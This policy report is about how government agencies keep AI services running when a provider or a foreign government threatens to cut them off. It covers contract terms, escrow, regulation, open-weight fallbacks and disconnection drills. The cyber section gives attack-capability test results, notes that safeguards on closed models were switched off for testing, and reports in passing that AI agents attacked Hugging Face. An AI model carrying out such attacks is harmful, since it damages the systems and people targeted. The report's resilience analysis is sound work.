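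### Keeping the service on during a dispute

Standard cloud terms often let the provider suspend an account over a security risk or a breach of its policies, and let it change those policies later. A closed list of grounds for suspension removes most of this discretion. The finance ministry's contract could allow suspension only for undisputed bills unpaid for 60 days, an attack running through the ministry's account, or a legal order that binds the provider. Suspending the tax system over a levy would then clearly breach the contract. The clause should also count lower quotas and weaker substitute models as suspension, or the provider could degrade the service without breaking the contract.

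The provider will probably charge more for giving up its discretion, or ask for a broad security exception that could make the list worthless. The ministry can limit the exception by requiring written evidence within a day, confining the suspension to the affected accounts, and making the provider restore them once the attack ends.

A notice period should cover non-renewal as well as suspension, and be at least as long as the replacement time. Suppose the finance ministry is entitled to 90 days' notice, the time it needs to replace the tax system, and the company is 80 per cent likely to honour the clause. With no fallback, the expected loss from a stoppage falls from $1,800m to $360m. If the chance of a stoppage is 30 per cent, refusing the company's demand has an expected cost of $108m, compared with $200m for conceding. The clause therefore saves $92m per threat, so a ministry that expects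 one threat in twenty years could pay up to $4.6m a year for it. But if replacement takes 120 days, a stoppage costs the ministry $600m even when the company gives the full notice.

The US government's standard disputes clause requires a contractor to keep working while the two sides argue over a claim. An AI contract could let the customer pay the part of a bill it accepts and deposit the rest with a third party until the dispute is settled. This would suit a dispute like Adani's with Bangladesh, where the two sides disagreed about the size of the debt. It would not have helped Sierra Leone, which did not have the money.

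Someone must also be able to settle disputes quickly. The International Chamber of Commerce's emergency arbitrators normally rule within 15 days of receiving a case. British construction law gives adjudicators 28 days, and both sides must follow the decision until a court or arbitrator replaces it. Fifteen days without the tax system would cost the ministry $300m, so fast arbitration is of little use unless the service keeps running in the meantime.

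Courts in some countries will not enforce an emergency arbitrator's order, so the contract should also let the ministry sue where the provider's engineers work. Governments can undermine arbitration too, as Bangladesh's High Court did when it halted the Adani case. Suppliers who have seen that happen will be slower to promise uninterrupted service.

### Exit help and the Broadcom case

An exit-help clause requires the provider to support the old system at an agreed price while the customer moves to a new one. Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the main Dutch roads and waterways, got this kind of help through a court. The agency uses VMware, software that lets one physical computer run many virtual ones, to manage tunnels, locks and bridges. For more than fifteen years it had held perpetual licences and bought support separately, three years at a time.

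The American company Broadcom bought VMware in November 2023 and switched its customers to subscriptions. ITdaily's *Court Imposes Penalty on Broadcom* reports that Rijkswaterstaat calculated its costs would rise by 85 per cent, from €2.14m a year to nearly €4m. The agency decided to leave VMware and expected the move to take two to three years. GIXtools' *Dutch court forces Broadcom to support VMware migration after 85% price hike* describes a series of short extensions, the last ending on 23 July 2025. Broadcom refused to help after that date, and refused to release the source code that would have let the agency arrange its own support.

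Rijkswaterstaat told Broadcom on 11 April 2025 that it would sue, and won on 27 June, according to Network World's *A timeline of Broadcom/VMware and Siemens licensing dispute*. The ruling came 26 days before support ran out. The District Court of The Hague ordered up to two years of updates, security fixes and technical help, for which the agency would pay €1.76m a year through its reseller. It set a penalty of €250,000 a day if Broadcom disobeyed, up to €25m. Neither ITdaily nor Techzine's *Court orders VMware to provide support to Dutch ministry* mentions an appeal, but both were news reports of the ruling and may predate one.

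Broadcom could easily afford the maximum penalty, as Techzine notes, but disobeying the order would soon have cost more than complying. The order cost Broadcom about €4.4m over two years compared with its new price, and the penalty would have passed that amount on the eighteenth day. Broadcom was probably more worried about other customers. The judge found that it had breached a duty of care. According to ITdaily, the reasoning rested on how Broadcom and VMware had behaved, not on the agency's status as a critical government institution, so other customers could try the same argument. However, GIXtools links the breach to systems that manage vital national infrastructure, so an ordinary company might find the argument harder to use.

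The ruling is weaker evidence for hosted AI services. Rijkswaterstaat's perpetual licences let it keep running the software, and the danger from missing security fixes would have grown slowly enough for a court to act. Accenture's *Op Weg naar Weerbare Virtualisatie* (2026), a report for the Dutch interior ministry, explains that a subscriber loses the right to use the software as soon as it stops paying. The subscriber therefore can't let a contract lapse for a few months to put pressure on the supplier, or move off the software in stages.

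T-Mobile, the American phone company, had a stronger contract. Its August 2023 deal with VMware included the right to buy a third year of support for about $5.3m, according to Licenseware's *VMware Exit Support Is a Priced Option, Not a Renewal*. Broadcom refused to honour that right, T-Mobile sued in New York in August 2025, and the court ordered Broadcom to provide the support. An appeals court upheld the order in April 2026.

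But the option ended on 3 August 2026, and T-Mobile was still moving off VMware a month earlier. Techzine's *T-Mobile USA wil af van VMware en strijdt om support* (2026) reports that Broadcom proposed charging $24m to support six products, and that T-Mobile replied that it had made only two support calls that year. A customer should negotiate an option that it can renew at a fixed price until its move is complete.

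The British supermarket chain Tesco went to court too, but lost its support while the case was pending. According to Slashdot, it has been paying another company for support since January, and says that even at "exceptional pace" it can't finish leaving before the end of 2027. Any damages Tesco wins will cover its bills but not the risks it ran in the meantime.

Rijkswaterstaat had chosen VMware as a supplier, and its trouble began when another company bought VMware. Accenture recommends that contracts routinely include a takeover clause. Such a clause could let the customer keep its old terms for a fixed period or leave without penalty, though the right to leave helps little if the customer has no alternative supplier.

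A state can also block the sale of a provider. The Dutch company Solvinity runs the platform behind DigiD, which citizens use to log in to public services. The Dutch government prohibited Solvinity's sale to the American company Kyndryl on public-interest grounds, and a court refused to suspend the ban, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Dutch court rejects request to suspend prohibition on public interest concerns*.

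### Export, escrow and step-in rights

An export clause entitles the customer to its data in a form that other systems can read. For an AI service, the customer also needs its instructions to the model, the examples it used to tune the model, its test questions and past answers from the model. The clause should leave out search indexes built with the provider's model, because a different model usually can't use them.

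Data export fails if a ministry waits until the service is about to stop. Copying 500 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes about 46 days, so the contract should provide for a weekly copy of whatever has changed. The ministry then pays to store everything twice and to check that the copies open.

Escrow means depositing code, model weights or documentation with a third party, who releases them when an agreed event occurs. Rijkswaterstaat could have used an escrow clause when Broadcom withheld the source code. The usual release event is bankruptcy. To protect against withholding, the contract should also list any suspension that falls outside the agreed grounds and lasts more than, say, five days. The third party must be able to act on evidence of the outage alone, or the provider can delay the release by disputing the reason for the outage.

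Many deposits would be useless when the customer needed them, because the code may be two versions old or lack the tools that turn it into a working program. The customer should pay for a full test each year in which its own engineers get the deposit running. Accenture notes that VMware's current product needs its licence revalidated every 180 days, even on machines with no internet connection. The deposit therefore has to include a licence that does not expire.

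Developers of frontier models will rarely agree to deposit their newest weights, which are worth billions and attract thieves. A ministry might instead get last year's model, which could be good enough for benefit letters if the ministry also has processors to run it.

A step-in right lets the customer take over running the service. It works best where the staff and equipment are nearby and separate from the provider's other operations. When the operator of the railway from London to Edinburgh could no longer meet its commitments in 2018, the British government used a power in railway law to take over the trains and staff in 39 days. But a ministry that shares a hyperscaler's buildings and engineers with thousands of other customers can't take them over. The right also costs money before anyone uses it, because the ministry needs a few people who know the system and have tested their passwords.

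### Penalties

The ordinary remedy for a broken contract is damages, but cloud contracts usually cap them, often at about a year's fees. If the ministry pays $80m a year, that cap would cover only four days of its losses. The contract should remove the cap for cases where the provider deliberately suspends service.

A fixed daily penalty works faster because the ministry does not have to prove its losses first. In the version of the tax example where the threat was credible, a stoppage cost the company $187m and backing down cost it $200m. If the company expected the stoppage to last more than 13 days, adding a penalty of $1m a day would make it cost more than backing down. Courts may refuse to enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the customer's interest in the service, but $1m against a daily loss of $20m should be enforceable. The ministry could also hold a bank guarantee, which it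 can draw on without waiting for a judgment.

### When another government gives the order

No contract clause can oblige a provider to break its own country's law, and Anthropic would probably have owed foreign customers no damages for obeying the June 2026 directive. A provider can promise to tell customers about such an order within the hour, challenge it, and use any time it allows to shut the service down in an orderly way. Only the provider's own government can promise not to issue the order. The EU sought that assurance in the summer and didn't get it, and Reiners reports that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since then.

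What the customer already holds is safer. The table lists terms the hypothetical customs agency might seek for its cargo-screening system, which runs on an American model and would take 60 days to replace.

| Clause | Term | Does it survive a foreign order? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | Three named grounds, with written reasons within a day | No |
| Notice | 90 days for any suspension, cut in quality or non-renewal | No |
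| Disputes | Service continues, disputed money goes to a third party | No |
| Arbitration | Binding decision in 15 days | No |
| Exit help | Current model and price for up to 180 days | No |
| Export | Weekly copy of risk rules, instructions, answers and test cases | Yes, for copies already made |
| Escrow | An older model, tested yearly, held in the agency's own country | Probably, if the holder has no American parent |
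| Step-in | None, because the system shares the provider's data centres | Not applicable |
| Penalty | €200,000 a day, backed by a bank guarantee | No |

Even a deposit at home is not completely safe, because American export rules can follow American software abroad.

### European and British rules

Regulation can give every customer contract terms that only the largest could negotiate on their own. The European Union and Britain have gone furthest in doing this for cloud services and for suppliers to the financial sector.

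| Rule | Customers covered | Main limits | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | Anyone buying cloud services in the EU, including public bodies | At most two months' notice to start a switch, then normally 30 days to complete it and at least 30 more to retrieve data | 12 September 2025, with switching fees banned from 12 January 2027 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A transition period for critical functions, its length left to the contract | 17 January 2025 |
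| Britain's critical third parties regime | Financial firms that use a designated supplier | First self-assessment within three months of designation | 1 January 2025, but only for suppliers the Treasury designates |

The Data Act is meant to help customers leave and does not forbid a provider from stopping service, but it may still help a ministry under threat. The provider has to keep the service running during the switch, so a ministry that gives notice on the day it receives a threat could claim service for up to two months of notice and 30 days of transition, which matches the 90 days the finance ministry needs. If moving in 30 days is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months, and the customer may also extend the transition once. It is unclear whether a provider could defeat the claim by ending the contract first under its own terms.

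The act's broad definition of cloud services probably covers access to an AI model over the internet. The act imposes lighter duties for custom-built systems, which are the hardest to replace. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing those duties further for custom-built systems under older contracts.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to have an exit plan for any critical service and a contract that obliges the supplier to keep working during the transition. In November 2025 European supervisors named 19 critical suppliers for direct oversight. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer.

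If one of these suppliers refuses to hand over information or admit inspectors, supervisors can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. For a company with sales of $200bn a year, that is about $5.5m a day. But the supervisors' recommendations about how the supplier runs its business are not binding. As a last resort, national authorities can tell banks to stop using the supplier, but this does not help a bank that the supplier has already cut off.

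In Britain, a designated supplier must plan for the orderly end of its services, including how it would help customers transfer to another supplier. Regulators can publicly censure a supplier or restrict its dealings with financial firms. A year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

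DORA and the British regime do not directly protect tax ministries or customs agencies, but these agencies can copy the exit terms into their tenders. Banks have already made the large cloud companies accept those terms, so the companies will find it harder to call them unworkable.

The Commission announced plans for a Cloud and AI Development Act in April 2025, partly to give public bodies a common policy for buying cloud services. The act is not yet law. Agencies should not wait for it, because the Data Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to application, and DORA took more than four.

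### Microsoft's promises to European governments

In April 2025 Brad Smith announced that if any government ordered Microsoft to suspend or end cloud operations in Europe, the company would contest the order by every legal means, including in court. Microsoft said it would write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, binding the parent company and all its subsidiaries. It also promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a court made it suspend services.

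Microsoft's promise to contest an order does not guarantee that it will win or that the service will stay on in the meantime. Anthropic needed 27 days to persuade a court to suspend the Pentagon's measures against it, and its foreign customers lost access to two models within hours of the June directive. A firm duty to sue is still useful when an order has a doubtful legal basis, as the June directive did. The duty also makes it harder for the company to give in quietly to protect its other business in Washington.

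The wording leaves out some likely cases. Karim Khan's case involved one official's email account, and American sanctions on one person are hardly an order to cease cloud operations in Europe. Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy in India without a direct order from anyone. A European customer cut off out of similar caution would have to rely on other parts of its contract. Town councils and hospitals also need to check whether their contracts contain the commitment, since Microsoft announced it for national governments and the Commission.

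The stored code is a form of escrow combined with a step-in right for partners. It is the more valuable promise because it would apply after Microsoft had lost in court. But a cloud the size of Microsoft's depends on thousands of engineers, constant security fixes and secret keys that prove an update is genuine. Partners that already run Microsoft's software in their own data centres, such as Bleu in France and Delos in Germany, would have a much better chance of keeping the service running than a company starting from the stored code. A government that plans to rely on the promise should ask to see a partner build a working service from the Swiss copy.

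### Drafting a use limit that cannot become a cut-off

None of these clauses need stop a supplier from refusing work it considers wrong. A contract can list that work in advance and limit what the supplier may do if the customer breaks the rule. A clause for a police contract might read:

> The Supplier does not license the Model for tracking people in bulk without individual suspicion. The Supplier publishes this limit and may not add to it during the term. If the Supplier believes the Customer has breached it, the Supplier may ask the Reviewer to decide within five working days, and supply continues until the Reviewer decides. If the Reviewer finds a breach, the Supplier may disable the function concerned at once, and may end the contract on 90 days' notice. It may not suspend any other service on this ground.

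Publishing the limit lets the public and the police see what the supplier has agreed to. Fixing it for the length of the contract prevents the supplier from inventing a new objection when it wants something else. The supplier should also hand over test results showing which ordinary police tasks the model refuses, because training can make it refuse tasks that the written limit doesn't cover.

The reviewer rules on borderline cases, such as the search for a bomber, so that neither side has the final say. The police can act first, and the reviewer's ruling then applies to later cases. Both sides have to agree on the reviewer before signing the contract, and the reviewer needs clearance to see secret work. A retired judge with a technical adviser might be suitable.

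To disable only the disputed function, as Microsoft did with the Israeli intelligence unit, a provider needs a system built in separable parts. If one model handles both bulk tracking and emergency calls, switching off the tracking may also stop the emergency calls, so the police should put the two on separate accounts from the start.

The clause is demanding for a supplier with a serious objection, which could spend a week helping with surveillance it believes is illegal and another 90 days supplying a customer it no longer trusts. The parties could shorten the review to 48 hours for the most serious uses. The supplier should also keep the right to withhold the next model, which puts pressure on the customer without stopping current work.

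Some governments will reject any limit a supplier sets beyond what the law requires, as the Pentagon did. Manes (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Supply Chain' Designation*, advises AI companies to expect government pressure and prepare their response. If a supplier publishes its limit before bidding, a government that objects can reject the bid before any service begins, so no one's service is interrupted.

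The clause is hardest to enforce on an air-gapped system, where the supplier can't see what the customer does. The contract could require the customer to keep sealed records of how it uses the model and open them only to the reviewer. An agency determined to break the limit could still run the work on a second copy of the model that keeps no records.

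## Building and testing technical fallbacks

A government agency can start a technical fallback without anyone's permission, so it can keep a service running even if the provider ignores the contract or a foreign government overrides it. To build a fallback, the agency ranks its tasks by how much harm losing each would cause, sets a minimum quality for each, chooses substitutes, keeps its prompts and tools portable, reserves computing capacity, and rehearses switching to the substitutes.

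### Deciding what to keep running

The invented customs agency would start from its inventory and might rank its tasks like this.

| Task | Harm if it stops | Minimum in an emergency | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening high-risk cargo | Dangerous goods get through within hours | Misses at most 1 dangerous consignment in 100 | Open-weight model on the agency's servers |
| Screening other cargo | Lorries queue by evening | A third of normal volume for a week | Older fixed rules |
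| Booking inspections by phone | Drivers wait without a slot | Nine callers in ten get a slot within an hour | Recorded menu and ten clerks |
| Fraud alerts | Lost duty, some of it recoverable later | Finds 80 per cent of the money that past alerts found | The same open-weight model, run overnight |
| Writing assistant | Annoyance | None | None |

The writing assistant comes last although it has 2,100 users. Cargo screening has two rows because ordinary cargo can wait, but explosives must not get through. Splitting a task this way keeps the fallback small, since only the dangerous part needs a good model.

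An agency should base the minimum performance it accepts from a fallback on what the job requires. An agency that insists on matching its current model's scores will reject substitutes that are good enough for a few weeks. If officers missed 1 dangerous consignment in 100 before the agency had a model, that is a reasonable maximum miss rate in an emergency.

The agency needs many test cases to show that a substitute stays under that ceiling. If the substitute catches all of 300 dangerous consignments from past records, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. Catching all of 30 would only rule out a miss rate above about 10 per cent. The agency also needs a limit on false alarms, because otherwise a model that flagged every lorry would pass.

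### Choosing substitutes and keeping the work portable

A second vendor is usually the quickest substitute, and an agency that already has an account can switch within hours. This works well in a dispute with one company but fails if one government orders both vendors to stop. An open-weight model on the agency's own machines would keep working under such an order, though the agency has to pay for hardware and for people who can run it. So would an older model held in escrow, if engineers have already got it running. Officers can also use paper forms, but they can handle only a small part of the volume that way.

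The agency can combine these fallbacks. It might send everything to the second vendor in the first hour, handle high-risk cargo on its own servers if that vendor stops too, and use officers to cover the time in between.

An agency can switch providers much faster if it has kept its work portable. Many providers accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) tried a new Chinese model on the day it appeared, using a command that works with any service that accepts this format. The command needs only the service's address, a key and the model's name. An agency can get the same flexibility by sending all its requests through its own small program, so that engineers can change providers in one place. That program must not run on the cloud the agency may need to leave.

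Two models that accept the same request format can still behave differently, so the agency should keep a second set of prompts written for the substitute, along with its own test cases and past answers. It also has to reset any thresholds. If officers open every container that the current model scores above 70, the right cut-off for the substitute might be 55.

Agents, meaning models that carry out a series of actions with software tools, need more preparation. The agency should define their tools and permissions in its own code rather than on the provider's agent platform, where it would lose them if the provider closed the account.

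### Sizing the fallback

Suppliers measure language-model work in tokens, pieces of text about three-quarters of an English word long. Suppose the customs agency uses 2 billion a day and a tenth of that is essential. The number of servers it needs, before adding a spare, is

T × e × k / (86,400 × s), rounded up

where T is tokens a day, e is the essential share, k is how much busier the peak is than the average, and s is the tokens one server handles each second. If the peak is four times the average, the agency needs about 9,260 tokens a second. At a planning figure of 2,500 a second per server, it would need four servers and a spare.

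Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, tested a 70-billion-parameter model on a machine with ten Nvidia L40 processors. With 100 people using it at once, half of the 100-token answers took longer than 23 seconds. With 500 people, half took longer than a minute. If a new question arrives whenever one finishes, the machine produces about 435 tokens a second in total with 100 users and 830 with 500.

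The newest equipment is far faster, but users wait longer when it runs at its headline speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports November results for an Nvidia rack of 72 processors. With 1,536 requests at once, the rack produced 48,929 tokens a second, but one user in ten waited more than 9.2 seconds for the first token. With five requests at once, nearly everyone got a first token within a fifth of a second, but total output fell to 804 tokens a second.

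| Measurement | Tokens a second per machine | Machines needed, with one spare |
|---|---|---|
| Planning figure | 2,500 | 5 |
| L40 server, 100 users | 435 | 23 |
| L40 server, 500 users | 830 | 13 |
| Nvidia rack, 1,536 requests | 48,929 | 2 |

The tests used different models and software, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Thirteen servers are enough for overnight fraud alerts, where a minute's delay does no harm, but an officer with a lorry waiting needs quicker answers, which could require 23 servers.

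Suppose each L40 server costs $120,000 and lasts four years, and power, space and two engineers add $400,000 a year. Thirteen servers would cost about $790,000 a year, and 23 about $1.1m. In the tax example, the stronger fallback was worth roughly $8m a year as protection against threats, so a ministry with that much at stake could easily afford either.

Renting is much cheaper. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists a leading open-weight model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If four-fifths of the essential tokens are input, the agency would pay $720 a day, or about $65,000 for a 90-day outage. But a foreign order could cut off a foreign host too. If an agency has its own servers, it can recover some of their cost by using them in normal times for low-priority work such as translation, which also shows that they still run.

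The token count can be misleading in three ways. The formula treats every token as output, which takes longer to process than input, so it probably overstates the need for a task that mostly reads documents. The count can understate the need for agents, which carry a growing history from step to step (NVIDIA, 2026). An agent that adds 2,000 tokens at each of 20 steps, and rereads everything each time, processes 420,000 tokens unless the software can reuse earlier work. The substitute may also use more tokens than the model it replaces. Kimi K3.1 Pro used 150 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's tests, against a median of 87 million for comparable models.

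Bigger models also need machines with more memory. Kimi K3, the previous version, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes when compressed to four bits each. That is nearly three times the memory of the L40 server. An agency that needs a model of that class has to buy or reserve something more like the Nvidia rack, which probably costs several million dollars.

### Reserving computing before a crisis

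An agency that plans to rent computing capacity should reserve it in advance. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the amount of new AI computing capacity installed each quarter doubles every nine months, but 72 per cent of the capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States.

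One agency needs only a tiny share of a large host's capacity. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which is 200,000 times the customs agency's essential work. But a cut-off affecting a whole country would leave every bank, hospital and ministry competing for the same few hosts at once. A reservation should therefore specify which machines the agency will get, preferably in its own country, and how quickly the host must hand them over.

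### How well a local model can answer the public

Branco and colleagues also provide the best direct evidence that a government can replace a commercial AI service with one it runs itself. Since January 2025, Portugal's government portal has had a chatbot, supplied by a large technology company, that answers questions about more than 2,300 public services. The University of Lisbon team built a competing chatbot using Gervásio 70B, an open model tuned for Portuguese. For each question, their system finds up to three relevant pages from the portal and gives them to the model with the question, a method called retrieval.

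They wrote 146 questions, then a longer, more conversational version of each. Most had an answer on the portal, but some were traps, such as how to claim back the cost of a tarot reading. Another model then scored each answer from 0 to 5 by how closely it matched a correct one.

| System | Direct questions | Wordier questions |
|---|---|---|
| Local 70-billion model with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 |
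| Commercial chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Local 70-billion model without retrieval | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Local 8-billion model with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The local system performed about as well as the commercial one. Retrieval raised scores by about half a point, so an agency that loses its model but keeps its documents well organized retains much of the system's value. The small model did clearly worse, even when given the same pages.

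The local system gave no useful answer to 6 per cent of the questions it should have handled, because it misclassified them as off topic. That is a safe way for a chatbot to fail, but it would still send more people to the phone lines. The scoring may also have favoured the local system, because the Llama model that scored the answers was the same one from which Gervásio 70B was built. The test covered looking up information, which is easier than deciding a claim.

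### How far behind the best open-weight models are

The models in the Lisbon test were already old by 2026, and newer ones are much better. In July, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work, which involved making spreadsheets and presentations from large collections of files. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model met 51 per cent of the marking criteria, against 56 per cent for Fable 5. However, Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than the closed model Claude Opus 4.8.

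Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it 93 days behind the best closed models by 3 December, based on when a closed model first reached the same score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

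Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the delay at about 4.4 months and concludes that either kind of model can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours. But that conclusion is based on the length of task a model completes half the time, and a 50% success rate is far too low for paying benefits.

The gap also depends on whether the test is public. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the leading open-weight model of June 2026. It downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it controlled, as an agency with a fallback would.

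| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions, public | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing reported software faults, public | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, private | 41.7% | 78.0% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles, public | 39.3% | 70.5% |

The gap was 6 points on the software test with public problems and 36 on the one with private problems. The private test may be harder, but developers can also tune a model to public problems, even by accident. An agency's own tasks aren't public either, so the agency should expect a substitute to do worse on them than its published scores suggest.

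### Cyber security and other work where the gap matters

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI tested Kimi K3's cyber attack skills. In one test, it had to build working attacks using 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It scored 32 per cent (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

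The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it six and seven times.

The agencies had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the scores suggest. The network had no defenders, and the tests measured skill at attacking, which is only a rough guide to how well a model finds and repairs flaws.

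Kimi K3.1 Pro has since reached the level the closed models were at in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports similar results for the two models on three new simulated networks, though neither finished AISI's hardest network. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, and believes this has broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, another Chinese model.

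An open-weight model can still be useful to a cyber agency. When OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models to help fend them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But open-weight models offer less protection against an attacker who has the newest model.

The gap is now small enough that most agencies could switch without much harm when looking up public information, translating, drafting letters and summarising files. It matters more for unfamiliar software work and for long tasks that an AI agent does alone. Even the best models are unreliable at these long tasks, so people need to check the work whichever model does it. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Kimi K3 led a test of automated office workflows with a score of 53 per cent.

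### Why fallbacks fail

Models from two vendors can fail together if they run on the same cloud, but they can also fail together because of a much smaller shared component. For example, if staff log in to the fallback through the main provider's identity service, they will be locked out of both systems when that provider cuts them off. Engineers should trace each system down to its data centre, login, internet addresses and security certificates.

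An agency that pays for a backup system but never runs it may not find out that it has stopped working until the day it needs it. Passwords can expire, a software update can break the connection to the case files, or the one engineer who understood the system can leave.

**The agents fit only one model.** Small differences in accuracy add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 20 steps without an error in 82 per cent of cases. At 97 per cent per step, it does so in only 54 per cent. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that Moonshot warns in its own release notes that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous. A substitute agent should therefore start without permission to change records, and staff should approve its actions until it has proved reliable.

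**Downloaded weights are out of date.** Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later. An agency that downloads a model and never replaces it falls further behind every month. Old weights also lack recent facts, such as new tariff codes, although retrieval can supply those. The agency can test new releases twice a year and keep the old copy until a new one passes.

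**The open-weight developer is foreign too.** It decides what its next model can do and on what terms it is released. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights. This was responsible, but it may make the model less useful to a cyber agency that wants to test its own defences. Kimi K3 also comes with a custom licence (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*), which lawyers should read before the agency relies on the model.

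Woodward and Rogoyski think open-weight models are a more capable hedge than most people assume, but also more politically exposed. Mozilla reports that Washington considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. It also found that none of sixteen notable open releases fully documented its training data, which makes hidden flaws harder to find. An agency can keep models from two countries and run them offline. Choosing an American model would mean giving up about three months of progress, by Raschka's measure.

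**Staff have forgotten the manual procedure.** In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 22 per cent of the time, down from 28 per cent before the clinics introduced it. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. A customs officer who has relied on AI to judge cargo lists for two years may well have lost some skill too, so the agency should have each officer work one shift a month without it.

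### Running a disconnection drill

During its one-hour block on a Sunday morning, the customs agency found a phone line that nobody had listed. A full drill has to last long enough to include a busy period and a change of shift. The agency should run the first full drill on a copy of the previous day's declarations, so that a failure doesn't delay real lorries.

On the day of the drill, engineers block all connections to the provider and disable its keys without telling the duty staff which systems will fail. The staff have to notice the problem, get permission to switch, start the fallback, and work through the day's essential tasks. The organisers mix in 300 past consignments that they know were dangerous. For drills on live traffic, they set a stopping rule, such as reconnecting if the queue passes two hours.

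The first drill might produce results like these.

| Measure | Target | Result | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to switch | 4 hours | 6 hours 50 minutes | Staff spent over 4 hours finding someone who could authorise it |
| Essential tasks completed | 90% | 83% | Cargo and fraud checks competed for the same servers |
| Dangerous consignments missed | At most 1% | 7 of 300, or 2.3% | Officers used the old model's risk threshold |
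| Time to switch back | 8 hours | 15 hours | Staff had to type in decisions made on paper |

The agency should measure switching time from the first failed request to the first correct result from the fallback. Measuring from when engineers begin work would leave out the four hours spent looking for a manager. That delay is the easiest to eliminate, because the agency can name three people in advance who may order the switch. The share of tasks completed should be calculated from all the tasks that arrived, including those that staff gave up on. The error rate is the least certain figure, since 7 misses in 300 are consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 5 per cent.

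These results should replace the guesses in the leverage estimate. A ministry that hasn't tested its fallback may believe it has the stronger one from the tax example when it has the weaker one, and so refuse a demand when meeting it would have done less harm.

The agency could reasonably run a short drill each quarter and a full one each year, plus an extra test whenever it changes its main model or its substitute. It can tell the provider that the drills succeed, which makes a threat to withhold service less attractive, but it should keep the detailed results to itself.

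### The first hours after a real threat

If the service has already stopped, staff should switch to the fallback before investigating. If the agency receives a threat while the service is still running, it has time to prepare, and the order of its actions matters.

1. **In the first 15 minutes**, whoever received the threat writes down the exact words, the demand and the deadline, and tells the duty lead. Nobody replies or promises anything.
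2. **The team moves its discussion** to phones and accounts that the provider doesn't run. A company that hosts the agency's email could cut that off too, as Microsoft did to Nayara.
3. **Within the first hour**, engineers copy everything that has changed since the last weekly export, including prompts, logs and recent answers. They do this before lawyers write to the provider, because an export works only while the account is open.
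4. **In the same hour**, officials find out what would restore normal relations and who is behind the threat. If the dispute is over a bill, the agency can pay the part it accepts. If another government gave the order, diplomats need to start work at once.
5. **By the second hour**, engineers start the fallback alongside the live service, claim the reserved computing and run the test cases.
6. **By the third hour**, the duty lead warns other agencies that use the same provider or expect to use the same reserve.
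7. **By the fourth hour**, the agency stops non-essential use, calls in officers who know the manual procedure, and moves one essential task to the fallback. The others follow if it works.
8. **Lawyers then send formal notice** under the contract and prepare to ask a court to keep the service on.
9. **Ministers reply last**, in writing and through one person. By then they know how much of the essential work the fallback is carrying, and can recalculate what refusing would cost.
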